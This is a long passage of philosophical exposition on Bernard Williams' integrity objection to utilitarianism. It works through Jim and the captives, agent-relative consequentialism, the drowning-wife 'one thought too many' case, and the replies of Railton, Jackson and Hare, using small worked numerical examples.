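Williams chose not to answer his own questions. He thought that Jim would probably have no time to reach a well-grounded decision, and that it might not even be decent to try. Jim might simply respond to the presence of the captives, and Williams suspected that it is often a good thing when people act in this way. That is a plausible description of a man in a terrible situation, but utilitarians can fairly complain that Williams endorses their answer, rejects their reason for it, and does not offer another.

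### What the captives want

The captives' plea suggests a better reason. If Jim refuses, all twenty will die. If he accepts and draws lots, each has a 95 per cent chance of living. Accepting is therefore better for every captive, and even the one he shoots would have died if Jim had refused. Since no captive loses anything, this reason doesn't require adding up gains and losses.

We can test how much this matters by changing the story while keeping the number of deaths the same.

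| Version | Deaths if Jim shoots | Deaths if he refuses | Who could object to the shooting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captives beg Jim to shoot one of them | 1 | 20 | Nobody in the row |
| The captain tells Jim to shoot a child who is in no danger | 1 | 20 | The child, who would have lived |
| The captives beg Jim not to cooperate with the captain | 1 | 20 | The captives, who have refused the bargain |

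A utilitarian who counts only lives has the same reason to shoot in every version. A utilitarian who counts satisfied preferences can give some weight to the captives' wishes, but he also has to count their families' wishes. He has no special reason to spare the child, because the child's wish to live is no stronger than any captive's.

Most people would probably think it much worse to shoot the child. If so, the number of lives saved cannot fully explain why shooting seems right in the original case. This supports Williams' claim that a utilitarian can get the right answer by asking the wrong questions. A utilitarian could reply that shooting the child is also right, and that we hesitate only because we are imagining the child's face and not the captives'. A utilitarian who says this is consistent, but loses the advantage of agreeing with most people about Jim.

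The captives' plea also weakens the case for refusing. Jim presumably objects to killing largely for the sake of the people who would be killed, and here those people are asking him to do it. Williams remarked that the captives, unlike George's wife, rightly have no interest in the agent's integrity. If Jim still refuses, he needs a reason he could explain to them.

### The charge of squeamishness

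If Jim raises the gun, feels sick and puts it down, a utilitarian may accuse him of self-indulgent squeamishness. Williams admitted that this accusation is powerful. If Jim's revulsion is only an unpleasant experience, it counts for almost nothing against nineteen lives, and Williams found it "almost indecent" to suppose that a utilitarian Jim should give it any weight.

As in George's case, however, the accusation does not settle whether Jim is right, because his revulsion expresses the thought that shooting a bound man would be wrong. Suppose an engineer is afraid to cross a bridge because she thinks it is cracked. Pointing out that her fear will last only a minute does not show that the bridge is sound. She may be mistaken, but we would have to inspect the bridge to find out.

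Williams also explained why the accusation unsettles people who are not utilitarians. We learn what we can live with partly through such feelings, so someone who regards all of them as events outside his moral self loses his sense of who he is morally.

Hojjat (2020), in *Utilitarianism and Integrity*, questions this last step. She denies that a person who does her moral duty must regard any bad feeling about it as outside her moral self. She thinks a dilemma always brings some discontent, and that its strength depends on how bad each option is and how close the options are in badness. A utilitarian Jim could therefore regard his horror as a fitting response to having only terrible options. This explains his horror at the death itself well, but it explains less well why he might be more horrified at shooting one man than at hearing that a stranger had accepted the same offer.

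### Clean hands

A related accusation is that Jim may be refusing in order to keep his own hands clean, and is willing to let nineteen people die for it. The philosopher Jonathan Glover had discussed this as a possessive attitude towards one's own virtue. In his 1976 paper, Williams called it moral self-indulgence and tried to say exactly what is wrong with it.

Williams concluded that self-indulgent people care about the wrong thing. A man may do something reckless because he loves Isolde, or because he likes to see himself as a great Tristan. Similarly, Jim might refuse because he cannot bear to kill the man in front of him, or because he is already imagining how he will tell the story at home. The refusal is the same, but only the second motive is self-indulgent. He added that such a difference in concern eventually shows in what people do. A vain Jim might be content once he had refused,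 while a Jim who cared about the captive would go on pleading with the captain.

Utilitarians can be self-indulgent in this way too. Williams imagined someone who, for the sake of the general welfare, abandons a person who depends on him. If he seems to care little about the people he is supposed to be helping, we may suspect that he mainly cares about being a benevolent man. But someone who gets himself killed doing what he takes to be his duty may be rash, though we would hardly call him self-indulgent, even if he would have done more good by staying at home.

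If integrity were a motive, a person acting on it would have to think about himself and his own character, which is what the critics find suspicious. Williams therefore denied that it is a motive, or even a virtue in the usual sense. People show integrity when they act on what they care about most deeply, and they think about those things rather than their own integrity, just as a generous man does not reason from the premise that he is generous.

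The words "not through me" are harder to interpret, since anyone who uses them is plainly thinking about his own part in events. Williams held that they do not express any particular motive. A person who says them might be afraid of pollution, too proud to let someone else's threats determine what he does, or horrified by killing. Williams thought that pride alone would be far too arbitrary a reason when innocent lives are at stake.

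All this defends Jim's character more than his decision. If he refuses, nineteen people who might have lived will die, whether he acts out of horror or vanity. A critic can drop the accusation about motives and say that Jim gives too little weight to their lives. That may well be true, but the critic must then argue that shooting is right and can no longer rely on our dislike of people who admire themselves.

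### Preventable harm

Two other critics, John Harris in *Williams on negative responsibility and integrity* (1974) and Nancy Davis in a 1980 paper, defended negative responsibility itself against Williams. *Preliminary objection to Williams*, a short account of the dispute, reports that both saw nothing wrong with the idea. If somebody is about to do something evil, we naturally think we should try to stop him. Suppose Jim could save all twenty captives by mentioning that he is a friend of the president, and he does not bother. The victims' relatives would be right to say that he could have prevented the deaths, and it would be no excuse that Pedro did the shooting.

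Hojjat adds that people need not be consequentialists to have such responsibilities. We always act in circumstances that other people have partly created, and our own projects can require us to deal with what they do. George wants chemical weapons abolished, so he has reasons of his own to worry about his rival's zeal. If Jim hates killing, he has a reason to stop Pedro. She therefore doubts that a sharp line separates negative responsibility from other kinds.

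These replies show that we are often responsible for harm we could have prevented. But Williams attacked the stronger claim that we are just as responsible for it as for harm we do ourselves. If the captain had only one captive, whom Pedro would shoot unless Jim wanted to do it instead, one man would die either way. If Jim were equally responsible whether he or Pedro fired, his only reasons to decline would be side effects, such as his own distress. And if Pedro were a miserable conscript who would have worse nightmares than Jim, a utilitarian would have to advise Jim to take the gun. Most people would think that Jim should decline without hesitation.

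Harris would probably not be moved, since he later rejected any moral difference between killing and letting die. He could say that we recoil from the offer because people who accept such offers are usually dangerous. But we can still think Jim should decline when we know he is harmless and would be acting out of kindness to Pedro.

*Preliminary objection to Williams* replies on Williams' behalf that he objected to how utilitarians demand negative responsibility, rather than to negative responsibility itself. Utilitarians require Jim to view the situation from no particular person's point of view, so his own loses its special authority. This reading fits what Williams said about Jim's verdict. Williams could agree that the twenty deaths give Jim a very strong reason to shoot, and still deny that they bear on Jim's decision in the same way as a killing Jim commits himself.

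### Intuitions trained for ordinary cases

R. M. Hare, who had taught Williams at Oxford, treated Jim's case as an attempted counterexample to utilitarianism and offered an explanation of why the utilitarian answer troubles us. In his view, our upbringing gives us moral intuitions suited to the situations we are likely to meet. People very rarely do good by shooting a bound prisoner, and they quite often persuade themselves that a killing is for the best when it is not, so we have good utilitarian reasons to bring children up to find such acts horrifying. But Jim's situation is so unusual that his horror is no guide to what he should do. Hare thought such cases call for critical thinking about consequences, and that Jim should shoot.

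This is probably the best utilitarian explanation of why a decent person would hesitate. It is less effective as a reply to Williams, who was inclined to accept the verdict and was more interested in how Jim has to treat his horror while he decides.

Williams thought utilitarians were fond of comparing feelings like Jim's to the guilt of a man who has lost his Catholic faith but still feels guilty when he misses Mass. That man can sensibly disregard his guilt, because he no longer believes he is obliged to attend and would be glad if the feeling went away. Jim, however, still believes that killing is terrible, and a utilitarian of Hare's sort wants him to go on believing it. Jim therefore has to stand by his horror in general but treat it as a misfiring habit on this occasion.

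People can sometimes learn to put a strong feeling aside, as a medical student does in the operating theatre while keeping the ordinary reluctance to cut into other people. Williams accepted that some feelings, such as those about promises and truth-telling, can adapt to utilitarian thinking up to a point. But a surgeon has years of training and a clearly marked setting in which to put her reluctance aside, while Jim has a few minutes in a town square. If he could put his horror aside as easily as a surgeon does, we might reasonably be afraid of him. Hare can reply that it would still be better if Jim put it aside this once. That seems right as a claim about what Jim should do, but it does not show that he is mistaken to find it difficult.

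### A separate ranking for each agent

A consequentialist who wants to recognise that difficulty could change the ranking of outcomes. In the early 1980s Amartya Sen proposed that the value of a state of affairs can be "evaluator-relative", meaning that it depends on the evaluator's position in that state of affairs. If Jim shoots a captive, he may correctly regard the result as worse than a villager does, because he is the one who killed. Later philosophers, including James Dreier and Douglas Portmore, developed the general method now known as "consequentialising". They start with the acts that a moral theory permits, then construct a ranking for each agent on which those acts always have the best outcomes.

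Suppose every death counts as −1 for everyone, and each killing counts as a further −k for the person who does it. From Jim's position, shooting is worth −1 − k and refusing is worth −20, so he should shoot only if k is less than 19.

| Whose ranking | Jim shoots one | Pedro shoots twenty | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, with k = 0 (utilitarianism) | −1 | −20 | Jim shoots |
| Jim's, with k = 5 | −6 | −20 | Jim shoots |
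| Jim's, with k = 30 | −31 | −20 | Jim refuses |
| A villager's, with k = 30 | −1 | −20 | Jim shoots |
| Pedro's, with k = 30 | −1 | −620 | Jim shoots |

If killing counts for Jim as five times worse than failing to prevent a death (k = 5), he should still shoot, as a utilitarian would advise. If k is 30, he should refuse. He is then under an agent-centred restriction, which forbids a person to do something even to prevent other people from doing more of it. George W. Harris (1989) argued in *Integrity and agent centered restrictions* that only a theory with such restrictions can account for integrity in Williams' sense. The restriction need not be absolute. With k at 30, Jim should still shoot if there are a hundred captives, and Williams also thought such exceptions sensible.

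The main drawback is that people no longer share one ranking of outcomes, whereas a utilitarian can tell everyone in the square to work towards the same result. When k is 30, Jim's best outcome is the one in which he refuses, and the villager's is the one in which he shoots. If she could trick him into firing by telling him the gun was empty, she would bring about the better outcome by her ranking and the worse one by his. Under the theory, she should make him do what he should not do, unless we also give her a reason not to deceive people.

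Even Jim's own ranking may change from one day to the next. Suppose that he will kill two people tomorrow unless he kills one today. With k at 30, two killings of his own count as −62 and one counts as −31, so he should kill today. Anyone who thinks he should not has to give more weight to killings he does now than to those he will do later, and his ranking on Monday will then differ from his ranking on Tuesday.

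In 1973 Smart had warned against a related move, counting "the state of having just kept a promise" as a consequence. He said that anyone who thinks we should keep promises for their own sake would then be a utilitarian, and we would say nothing by recommending utilitarianism. The value of k raises the same worry. We could find it only by asking how many lives would have to be at stake before Jim ought to shoot, so we can't use it to answer that question. Defenders can reply that a ranking is still useful for comparing theories and for dealing with risk, as when the gun may not be loaded.

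Williams would probably have had a different complaint, since he did not want integrity weighed against other values, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy names Sen among those who weigh it. If Jim refuses, it is because he cannot bring himself to kill the man in front of him, not because a world in which he has killed is worse from his point of view.

Consequentialists who adopt separate rankings also lose one of their best arguments. They often ask how it could ever be right to bring about a worse outcome when a better one is available, which is hard to answer as long as "better" means the same thing to everyone. If it means only "better from Jim's position", a critic can ask why Jim's position should matter so much when twenty people are about to die, and the consequentialist can no longer answer by pointing to what is best for everyone.

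## The drowning wife and "one thought too many"

Jim has no ties to any of the captives, but Williams also considered a man who loves one of the people he could save. Two people, one of them the man's wife, are drowning and in equal danger, and he can rescue only one. Williams took the case from Charles Fried, an American legal philosopher, and discussed it in his 1976 paper *Persons, character and morality*.

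Fried wanted to show that the man may save his wife without treating the stranger unfairly. According to Callcut (2005), in *Tough Love*, Fried reasoned that drawing lots would be fair when no impartial consideration favours either person. But the outcome already depends on luck, since the stranger's husband might just as easily have been the one on deck. The man is therefore no more unfair in acting on his love than a lottery would be.

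Williams objected to the idea that the man needs this argument, not to the conclusion that he may save his wife. His wife might hope that he jumped in simply because it was her. If his motive, fully spelled out, also included the thought that morality allows a husband to put his wife first in such an emergency, he had what Williams called "one thought too many".

### Kantians and utilitarians

Williams aimed the paper largely at philosophers influenced by Kant. He named Rawls and Thomas Nagel, and remarked that Fried showed signs of leaving Kantian thinking but tended to return to it. Kantians hold, roughly, that moral reasons must be reasons for any rational person. A Kantian husband therefore looks for a principle that would permit anyone in his position to save his wife.

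The case challenges every theory that derives our special concern for some people from equal concern for all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) calls philosophers impartialists if they accept such a derivation or see nothing admirable in partiality. Partialists think that some partiality is morally admirable and does not rest on anything impartial.

Utilitarianism may not even permit the man to save his wife. Suppose that she would lose 900 units of well-being by dying, and that the stranger, who is a little younger, would lose 950. The man's love for his wife counts only as the 200 units he would lose if she died, and the stranger's husband would also lose 200 if the stranger died. Saving the wife preserves 1,100 units and saving the stranger preserves 1,150, so according to utilitarianism the man ought to save the stranger.

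If the stranger were single, saving the wife would produce the higher total, 1,100 against 950. But any passer-by would have the same reason to save her as her husband has. A utilitarian values the marriage for what it contributes to the total, and it contributes the same amount whoever does the rescuing.

### Stocker's hospital visitor

In the same year, Michael Stocker described a similar disappointment. You are in hospital, bored after a long illness, and Smith comes across town to see you again. You thank him warmly for being such a good friend. He protests that he is only doing what he thinks is his duty, or what will do the most good. At first you take this for modesty. Then you realise he means it, and that he came because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more or would be easier to cheer up.

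The husband in Williams' example has a thought he should not need, whereas Smith lacks a motive you thought he had. Stocker (1976), in *A modern etikai elméletek skizofréniája*, a Hungarian translation of "The Schizophrenia of Modern Ethical Theories", complains that nearly all modern theorists deal with reasons, values and justification and neglect motives. By "schizophrenia" he meant a split between a person's motives and his reasons. Smith is not visiting as a friend if he is moved by what a utilitarian regards as the reason to visit, but if he is moved by friendship, his motive is not what the theory says makes the visit worthwhile. According to the website Horizon of Reason, the argument's main premise is that we should be able to take a theory's reasons as our motives.

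That premise is open to doubt. A pianist may play best when she thinks only about the music, although the hall has booked her to raise money for a hospital. Her motive differs from the justification for the concert, but nothing is obviously wrong with her. A utilitarian can add that Smith is not good at cheering people up, since a visit from a friend would have made you much happier. But Smith cannot become your friend just by deciding to cheer you up more efficiently. If utilitarians want the benefits of friendship, they have to explain how someone who accepts their theory can be a friend.

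### When the thought is one too many

Williams' phrase leaves it unclear what is wrong with the husband's thought. Perhaps he should not have it while his wife is drowning, or perhaps he should never have it. Or perhaps the thought is acceptable at any time, as long as he does not need it to justify saving her.

If the only problem is that the husband pauses to reason, utilitarians have little to worry about. Smart's rescuer also jumps in without calculating, since a man who stops to reason may lose both swimmers. According to Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019), Troy Jollimore asks for more than speed and holds that the husband should think of nothing but his wife's danger. Raja Halwani replies that this "sounds terrible". He agrees that the man should act because his wife is drowning, but not that he should have no other thoughts. If there is a lifebelt at the man's feet, for example,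 one hopes he notices that he could throw it to the stranger on his way in.

Forbidding the thought at all times would be too strict. A ferry captain whose wife often travels on his ship ought to ask himself, before anything goes wrong, whether he could treat her like any other passenger, and asking this does not mean he loves her less.

In a 2012 essay, the American philosopher Susan Wolf thought that a husband can have one thought too many even when he reflects calmly at home, not just during the rescue. He may care a great deal about morality, but if he has resolved never to act out of love without moral permission, he has ranked his commitments in a way that his wife might reasonably regret. This fits Wolf's general view of morality. According to a review of her collected essays, *The Variety of Values*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she holds that if morality overrides every other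 practical concern, people will not be free to live good and rewarding lives and will be less inclined to do what morality requires.

Callcut makes the same point by changing the case. Suppose the man is captain of the ship and can save either his wife or a large group of passengers. Callcut thinks saving her would now be wrong, at least on the face of it. But he finds it neither realistic nor attractive to suppose that a man's devotion extends only as far as morality permits. Williams wrote that deep attachments always risk offending against the impartial view.

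This seems to be the best reading of Williams' objection. A husband may never think about whether he is permitted to save his wife, but if he would let go of her hand on learning that he wasn't, he still treats his love as something that needs approval. Williams claims that people cannot love deeply and also guarantee that they will never face a conflict like the captain's. The objection does not show that the captain should save his wife, and the families of the drowned passengers would have a serious complaint if he did.

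One could try to remove the conflict by changing our idea of love. The philosopher J. David Velleman, who defends a Kantian view, argues that to love someone is to respond to her value as a person, which everyone shares. He agrees that the man should save his wife, but because of the commitments and dependencies of their marriage, not essentially because of his love. Callcut considers this close to a refutation of Velleman's account, since the obvious reason for the man to save her is that he loves her. Velleman rightly points out that one can love a cranky grandfather without wanting to spend time with him. This shows that love is not simply a wish for someone's company, but it doesn't show that love is impartial.

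### John, Juan and the tennis player

The American philosopher Peter Railton gives the most detailed consequentialist reply in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). He begins with a couple who seem to confirm Williams' worry. A friend praises John for the care he takes of his wife, Anne. John answers that people should help when they are especially well placed to, that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone else, and that he gets a lot of satisfaction out of it. Railton thinks Anne would be hurt to hear this, because she might have hoped that John looked after her partly for her own sake.

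Railton also describes Helen, who has supported her friend Lisa through a long depression. When Lisa thanks her, Helen replies that Lisa deserved it after all she had done for Helen, and that they had agreed to stick together. Helen reasons about duties, not consequences, but Lisa may still find her answer chilling. Railton, like Williams, therefore does not think the problem is unique to consequentialists.

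Railton approaches a solution through an old puzzle about happiness. People who think only about their own happiness often end up less happy than people who care about other things. He compares them to a tennis player so obsessed with winning that he plays badly. A coach tells the player to concentrate on the game itself, and he comes to love it and wins more. The player would have dropped the new approach if it had not worked, but that does not make his love of the game a pretence.

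Railton then separates the criterion of rightness from the decision procedure, much as Smart did. He calls his criterion objective consequentialism, which holds that an act is right if it would in fact do the most good, however the agent came to choose it.

A sophisticated consequentialist is committed to leading the life that does the most good, but not to any particular way of making decisions. If calculating would spoil his marriage, he has a consequentialist reason not to calculate. Railton counts knowledge, autonomy and solidarity as goods alongside happiness, so he is not a utilitarian. But a utilitarian can adopt the same structure and count only well-being.

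Railton's example is Juan, who says that he does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her, and that after all they have been through, doing so is almost part of him. His friend asks about all the needier people he could be helping. Juan replies that the world is better when people can have relationships like his, that nobody could have them if everyone kept asking who was most in need, and that people who try to save the world alone tend to burn out. He adds that one can't always put family first.

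Juan can therefore defend his marriage on consequentialist grounds, but these are not his usual reasons for looking after Linda. Railton says Juan's motives satisfy a counterfactual condition. Juan does not ordinarily act for the sake of doing what is right, but he would try to live differently if he came to think his way of life was morally indefensible.

### The extra trip

Juan and Linda work in different cities and usually meet every other week. One week she sounds low, and Juan pays for an extra trip to see her. He knows that he could send the fare to Oxfam, which would use it to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, and that this would do more good even after counting Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt.

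Suppose that the trip produces 10 units of well-being and the well would produce 60. Railton accepts that Juan does the wrong thing by taking the trip, since it produces 50 units less, but thinks that he may still have the right character. If Juan makes 40 such trips in his life, he forgoes 2,000 units. A man who could stay at home and write the cheque would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might also become more cynical and self-centred. If he would then do 3,000 units less good in other ways over his life, the devoted Juan does 1,000 units more good overall. In that case, the best character available to Juan will sometimes lead him to do what he knows is wrong.

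Railton thus applies a direct criterion to acts while defending dispositions that often depart from it. Unlike some indirect consequentialists, he does not say that the trip is right because it comes from a good character. This is a good answer to Stocker, since Juan acts from love and need not hide the justification from himself. But Juan has not yet had to choose between Linda and the life that does the most good.

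### When the condition is triggered

Imagine Juan is a water engineer, and a relief agency offers him a ten-year post in a remote region. Linda has to stay and look after her father, and they both know the marriage would not survive. The figures below are totals for the ten years.

| Juan's choice | Well-being of Juan and Linda | Good done for others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays with Linda | 400 | 600 | 1,000 |
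| Leaves her, with no post to go to | −200 | 800 | 600 |
| Leaves her for the post | −200 | 1,500 | 1,300 |

Until the offer arrives, Juan does the most good by staying, and nothing disturbs his marriage. After it arrives, he would do 300 units more good by leaving. Linda has not changed, and he loves her as much as before. But if he is committed to leading the life that does the most good, he now has to try to leave her.

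Railton could answer that we cannot turn love on and off, and that a sensible person does not reconsider his marriage whenever he sees a way to do more good. He concedes that even a committed sophisticated consequentialist will not satisfy the condition perfectly. He could also apply his argument about the extra trip. Perhaps a man capable of leaving Linda for the post would have been a worse husband all along and done less good over his whole life. In that case Juan should have a character that makes him stay.

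This saves the marriage but creates a problem. If Juan would stay even if leaving would do more good, the condition no longer governs what he does. He is simply a man who loves his wife, and a consequentialist observer can approve. Railton is willing to accept this. He imagines a demon who punishes humanity unless people reason like Kantians, and says that consequentialists would then have good reason to become Kantians, which would not make their theory false. But if the condition does still govern Juan, Linda's place in his life depends on what he could achieve without her.

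### Is it still love?

Railton denies that love has to be unconditional. A person who loves both his wife and his child cannot put each of them first in every conflict, yet he can love both for their own sakes. Linda's needs must give Juan a reason to act directly, but that reason need not always outweigh others. Friendships that fade when people move away or change were still real while they lasted. Railton sums this up as "contingency is not expendability". He challenges anyone who doubts Juan's love to show that this particular condition would destroy the marriage.

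Cocking and Oakley (1995) take up that challenge in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*. They argue that Railton is wrong to look for the problem only in a consequentialist's motives, because the conditions that govern a relationship also help to determine what kind of relationship it is. Suppose that a young lawyer enjoys a senior partner's company and never thinks about his career when they are together, but would drop her as soon as knowing her stopped helping it. His motives when he is with her are beyond reproach, but she would probably not call him a friend if she knew he would drop her.

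A consequentialist can fairly say that the lawyer is selfish and Juan is not, but Linda's worry need not be about selfishness. Railton himself remarks, in a note about people who pursue only their own happiness, that what a commitment is contingent on probably matters, as well as how contingent it is. If Linda would leave Juan on learning that he had committed a terrible crime, her love depends on something about him, whereas Juan would leave her because of a fact about strangers and pipelines. He would also have to leave for a post that raised the total only from 1,000 to 1,001.

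The same reasoning applies to replacing one person with another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on friendship (2008) mentions the question of whether one may "trade up" when someone new comes along. If Juan met Maria and could do slightly more good as her husband, even after allowing for the pain of a divorce, the condition would again require him to leave.

Much therefore depends on how we state the condition. Most decent people's love has some moral limit, and if Juan would change his life only when it had become indefensible, it would be unreasonable to deny that he loves Linda. But a consequentialist has a higher standard, because he has to ask whether any available life would do more good, and love that lasts only until he finds such a life seems much less like love. Railton's claim that Linda need not be saddened by Juan's remarks is plausible, because Juan mentions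 only the less demanding condition.

Railton also points out that some distance can be good for love. An overprotective husband may need to step back to see what his wife needs, and a parent may need a sense of fairness to notice that he is favouring one child. People who refuse to look at their lives from outside may be cut off from everyone beyond their own circle. Railton adds that women's demands for equality disrupted projects around which many men had built their lives, which is hardly a reason to oppose equality. These are good reasons for Juan to remain open to criticism, but they do not show that he must be ready to leave whenever leaving would increase the total good.

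*The Alienation Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, describes an alternative to Railton's strategy called subsumption, the idea that direct concern for particular people can be part of a utilitarian's motivation. Like Chappell's token-pluralist, the husband can want his wife to do well for her own sake. But he must care about the stranger in the water in the same way, and his wife was hoping for more than that.

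### Jackson and the limits of knowledge

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson tried to justify special concern for those close to us without giving their well-being extra weight. Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, starts from the fact that we have to act on what we know. His example is Jill, a doctor treating a minor skin complaint. One drug will relieve it. Of two others, one would cure it completely and the other would kill the patient, and she cannot tell which is which. If relief is worth 50, a cure 100 and death −1,000, the expected value of choosing blindly between the two risky drugs is

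½ × 100 + ½ × (−1,000) = −450.

By Railton's criterion, the right act is to give the cure, which Jill cannot identify. Jackson says she ought to give the safe drug. On his view, an act is right if it has the highest expected value given what the agent believes, using the values a consequentialist assigns to outcomes.

*Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem* (Heydari Fard, 2018) explains how this is also meant to answer Williams and Stocker. Jackson thinks that a good person's desires should rank outcomes as a consequentialist does, but that maximising expected value should not be one of those desires, because that would count the same value twice. She does not have to deliberate either. Jackson described spontaneous action as "action without conscious reviewing of belief". So Smith could visit you in the hospital because he wants you to feel better, without thinking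 about the general good.

To explain why we should look after our family and friends, Jackson compares two ways of policing a football crowd. The officers can roam the ground looking for the worst trouble, or each can take charge of one section. They will probably do better if each has a section, because each officer gets to know one group of people and can follow up on what she starts. Our family and friends are like our section. We know what they need, they trust us, and we are there the next day to see whether our help worked.

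Suppose that Maya can spend her evenings teaching her son to read, or teaching a child across town whom she has never met. Success would be worth 10 units to her son and 20 to the other child, who is further behind. She has an 80 per cent chance of success with her son and a 30 per cent chance with the stranger. The expected values are

0.8 × 10 = 8 and 0.3 × 20 = 6,

so she ought to teach her son. She counts both children equally, and still has a reason to favour her own.

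But if a good report from the other child's school raises her chance of success to 50 per cent, the expected value of teaching him rises to 10, and Maya ought to leave her son to someone else. Her obligation changes as soon as her chance passes 40 per cent, even though her relationship with her son is the same and she has only learned more about another child.

*Consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (2009), a chapter by the philosopher Michael Smith, describes a case with no ignorance at all. Bloggs has $100 to give to either his child or a stranger. He believes that the stranger would benefit slightly more from spending it than the child would, and that the consequences are otherwise the same. He gives it to his child. Jackson's argument cannot justify this, although most people would think it perfectly all right.

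Better information has also weakened the argument outside such examples. A Victorian parent could know very little about what a pound would do for a particular village overseas. Researchers now publish estimates of what donations to health programmes achieve, and some rest on better evidence than most parents' guesses about music lessons. Jackson can still say that parents' knowledge is valuable where the child needs their time, since nobody can love or bring up a child by donation, but his argument is much less convincing where the child only needs their money.

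The drowning wife is an even harder case for Jackson. Her husband may know her tastes and medical history better than anybody, but he does not need that knowledge to pull her out of the water. If he can see that the stranger is just as easy to reach and would lose slightly more by dying, then by Jackson's reasoning he should save the stranger.

### Other ways to make room for love

One can defend partiality without Jackson's claims about efficiency. A 2003 post on the group blog Crooked Timber asks what sort of world we would choose if we did not know who we would be. Its author would prefer one in which parents love their children and pay special attention to them, and infers that doing so is permissible. *The Special Obligations Objection*, from the same online textbook, adds that most people need close relationships to stay emotionally healthy and motivated. Smith similarly thinks the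 objection is best understood as the worry that if many of us tried to maximise impartial value, we would give up the projects that make our lives worth living and all end up worse off.

These are strong reasons for a utilitarian to want people to have families and look after them. But they support partiality as a general practice, not necessarily each choice to favor one's family. Bloggs can agree that the world needs loving parents and still conclude that his $100 should go to the stranger.

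A consequentialist can instead give up the idea that everyone counts equally from every point of view. Chappell, on his blog Philosophy, et cetera (2014), says that we could reasonably accept or reject the view that we should care more about our loved ones' welfare, but that accepting it would at most be a reason to adopt an agent-relative form of consequentialism, like the theories that give Jim his own ranking of outcomes. If the husband counts his drowning wife's well-being double, her 900 units become 1,800, and he may save her instead of a stranger who would lose 950. But if he could instead save two such strangers, who would lose 1,900 between them, he must let her drown. His wife might be glad that he gives her extra weight, but she could still wish that he had not needed to know how much before saving her.

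## The utilitarian elite, and a theory few people should believe

Smart, Hare and Railton all thought that people often do more good when they are not trying to do the most good. Smart's rescuer jumps into the river without calculating, Hare would bring children up to find killing horrifying, and Railton's Juan looks after Linda because he loves her. Williams thought that utilitarians who consistently defended their theory this way would end up with either a world in which nobody thinks as a utilitarian, or one in which a few people do and have to manage the rest.

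### Rules of thumb

Smart used the defence cautiously. He wanted utilitarians to rely on ordinary moral rules mainly to save time, and sometimes to guard against bias. Suppose a man has informally promised to take one job and is then offered a better-paid one. He may well exaggerate the good he could do with the money and play down the harm of breaking his word, so he is probably wise to trust the rule about promises. G. E. Moore had argued on utilitarian grounds that people should never think as utilitarians in particular cases. Smart thought Moore exaggerated both our bias and the usefulness of rules.

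In his half of Smart and Williams, Williams compares such rules to a company's routine for handling gas bills. If a wrong bill loses the company £2 and having a clerk stop the process to check costs £5, the company should let the bills go out unchecked. But if a clerk has already found a mistake, he should correct it, because the company has already paid for his time. Similarly, a utilitarian who has noticed that breaking a rule would do more good has no reason left to keep it.

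He also has to watch for signs that a case may be exceptional, so he cannot be too spontaneous. Smart approved of a husband who offers to wash up simply because he sees his wife is tired. Williams pointed out that the more a person acts this way, the less likely he is to notice when his feelings mislead him. Williams added drily that if spontaneity turns out to be useful, "doubtless we can organize some spontaneity".

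But a utilitarian could argue for going much further than Smart did. Williams imagined that people might be happiest when they act, and see others act, with spontaneity and zest. Many of their acts would be wrong by a direct utilitarian standard, because something else would have done more good, but nobody could correct them without spoiling the zest. A utilitarian should then leave these people alone. By the same reasoning, he has to ask whether his own habits of mind do the most good.

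### The televised reservation

Williams illustrated the point with a case that he admitted was fanciful. The citizens of an enlightened utilitarian community have begun to make reckless decisions and grumble about arrangements that scientists have shown to be for the best. The government therefore sets up a reservation for people with profoundly non-utilitarian beliefs, of an Old Testament or magical kind, and leaves them to get on with their lives. It secretly films them and broadcasts the worst results to everyone else, as a reminder of what happens to people who are not utilitarians.

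Suppose that a family on the reservation refuses to see a doctor because of a taboo, and loses 50 units of well-being. Viewers are so shocked that they make better decisions and gain 80 units. The refusal has raised the total by 30, so by a direct utilitarian standard it may well have been right. But the broadcast works only because viewers think the refusal was wrong. The family thinks it was right, but only because they hold the taboo sacred. Only a few officials understand why it may have been right by the utilitarian standard.

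A utilitarian can object that the secret would get out and that the harm from the scandal would outweigh the good the broadcasts did. That is a sensible reason not to try the scheme, but Williams was asking what would follow if it worked. Even if the best possible world is the one with the most right acts, the people in it may not be trying to do what utilitarians would recognise as right. Utilitarians also have no reason to share out the apparently wrong acts fairly, so one group might have to perform most of them.

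### Pre-emptive conflict

Williams gave two reasons to believe that widespread utilitarian thinking could be a disaster in the actual world. The first is that people value many qualities in each other that are not at all utilitarian, and much of their happiness depends on these qualities, while the second concerns conflict.

A utilitarian must always take the least bad action that will prevent the worst outcome. An opponent who knows this may raise the stakes, which forces the utilitarian to respond and escalates the conflict. Each of the utilitarian's responses may be the best one available, but together they are disastrous. Williams compared this to the Prisoner's Dilemma, a problem in game theory in which two players choose rationally and both end up worse off than they could have been.

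A simplified, one-round example shows how a utilitarian's reputation can do harm. Suppose a utilitarian government and its neighbour can each strike first or hold back. The utilitarian government wants as few deaths as possible across both countries, while its neighbour cares only about deaths in its own.

| What happens | Deaths in the utilitarian country | Deaths in the neighbouring country | Total |
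|---|---|---|---|
| Neither strikes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Only the neighbour strikes | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Only the utilitarian government strikes | 100 | 300 | 400 |
| Both strike | 400 | 200 | 600 |

Both sides do best if neither strikes. But the utilitarian government should strike if it thinks an attack is more likely than not. At a probability of 60 per cent, for instance, holding back leads to 0.6 × 1,000 = 600 deaths on average, and striking leads to 0.4 × 400 + 0.6 × 600 = 520. The neighbouring government can make the same calculation. If it holds a military exercise and sees that the utilitarians are alarmed, it will expect them to strike. It will then strike too, since it would lose 200 people by striking and 300 by holding back. The result is a war that neither side wanted, in which 600 people die.

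If everyone knew that the utilitarian government would never strike first, its neighbour would have no reason to attack out of fear. Restraint is still risky, because some governments attack anyway. If the chance of this is r, restraint leads to 1,000r deaths on average. That is fewer than the 600 deaths when both sides strike, as long as r is below 60 per cent. But announcing restraint would not be enough, because the neighbour knows that a utilitarian government would strike if it thought that was for the best.

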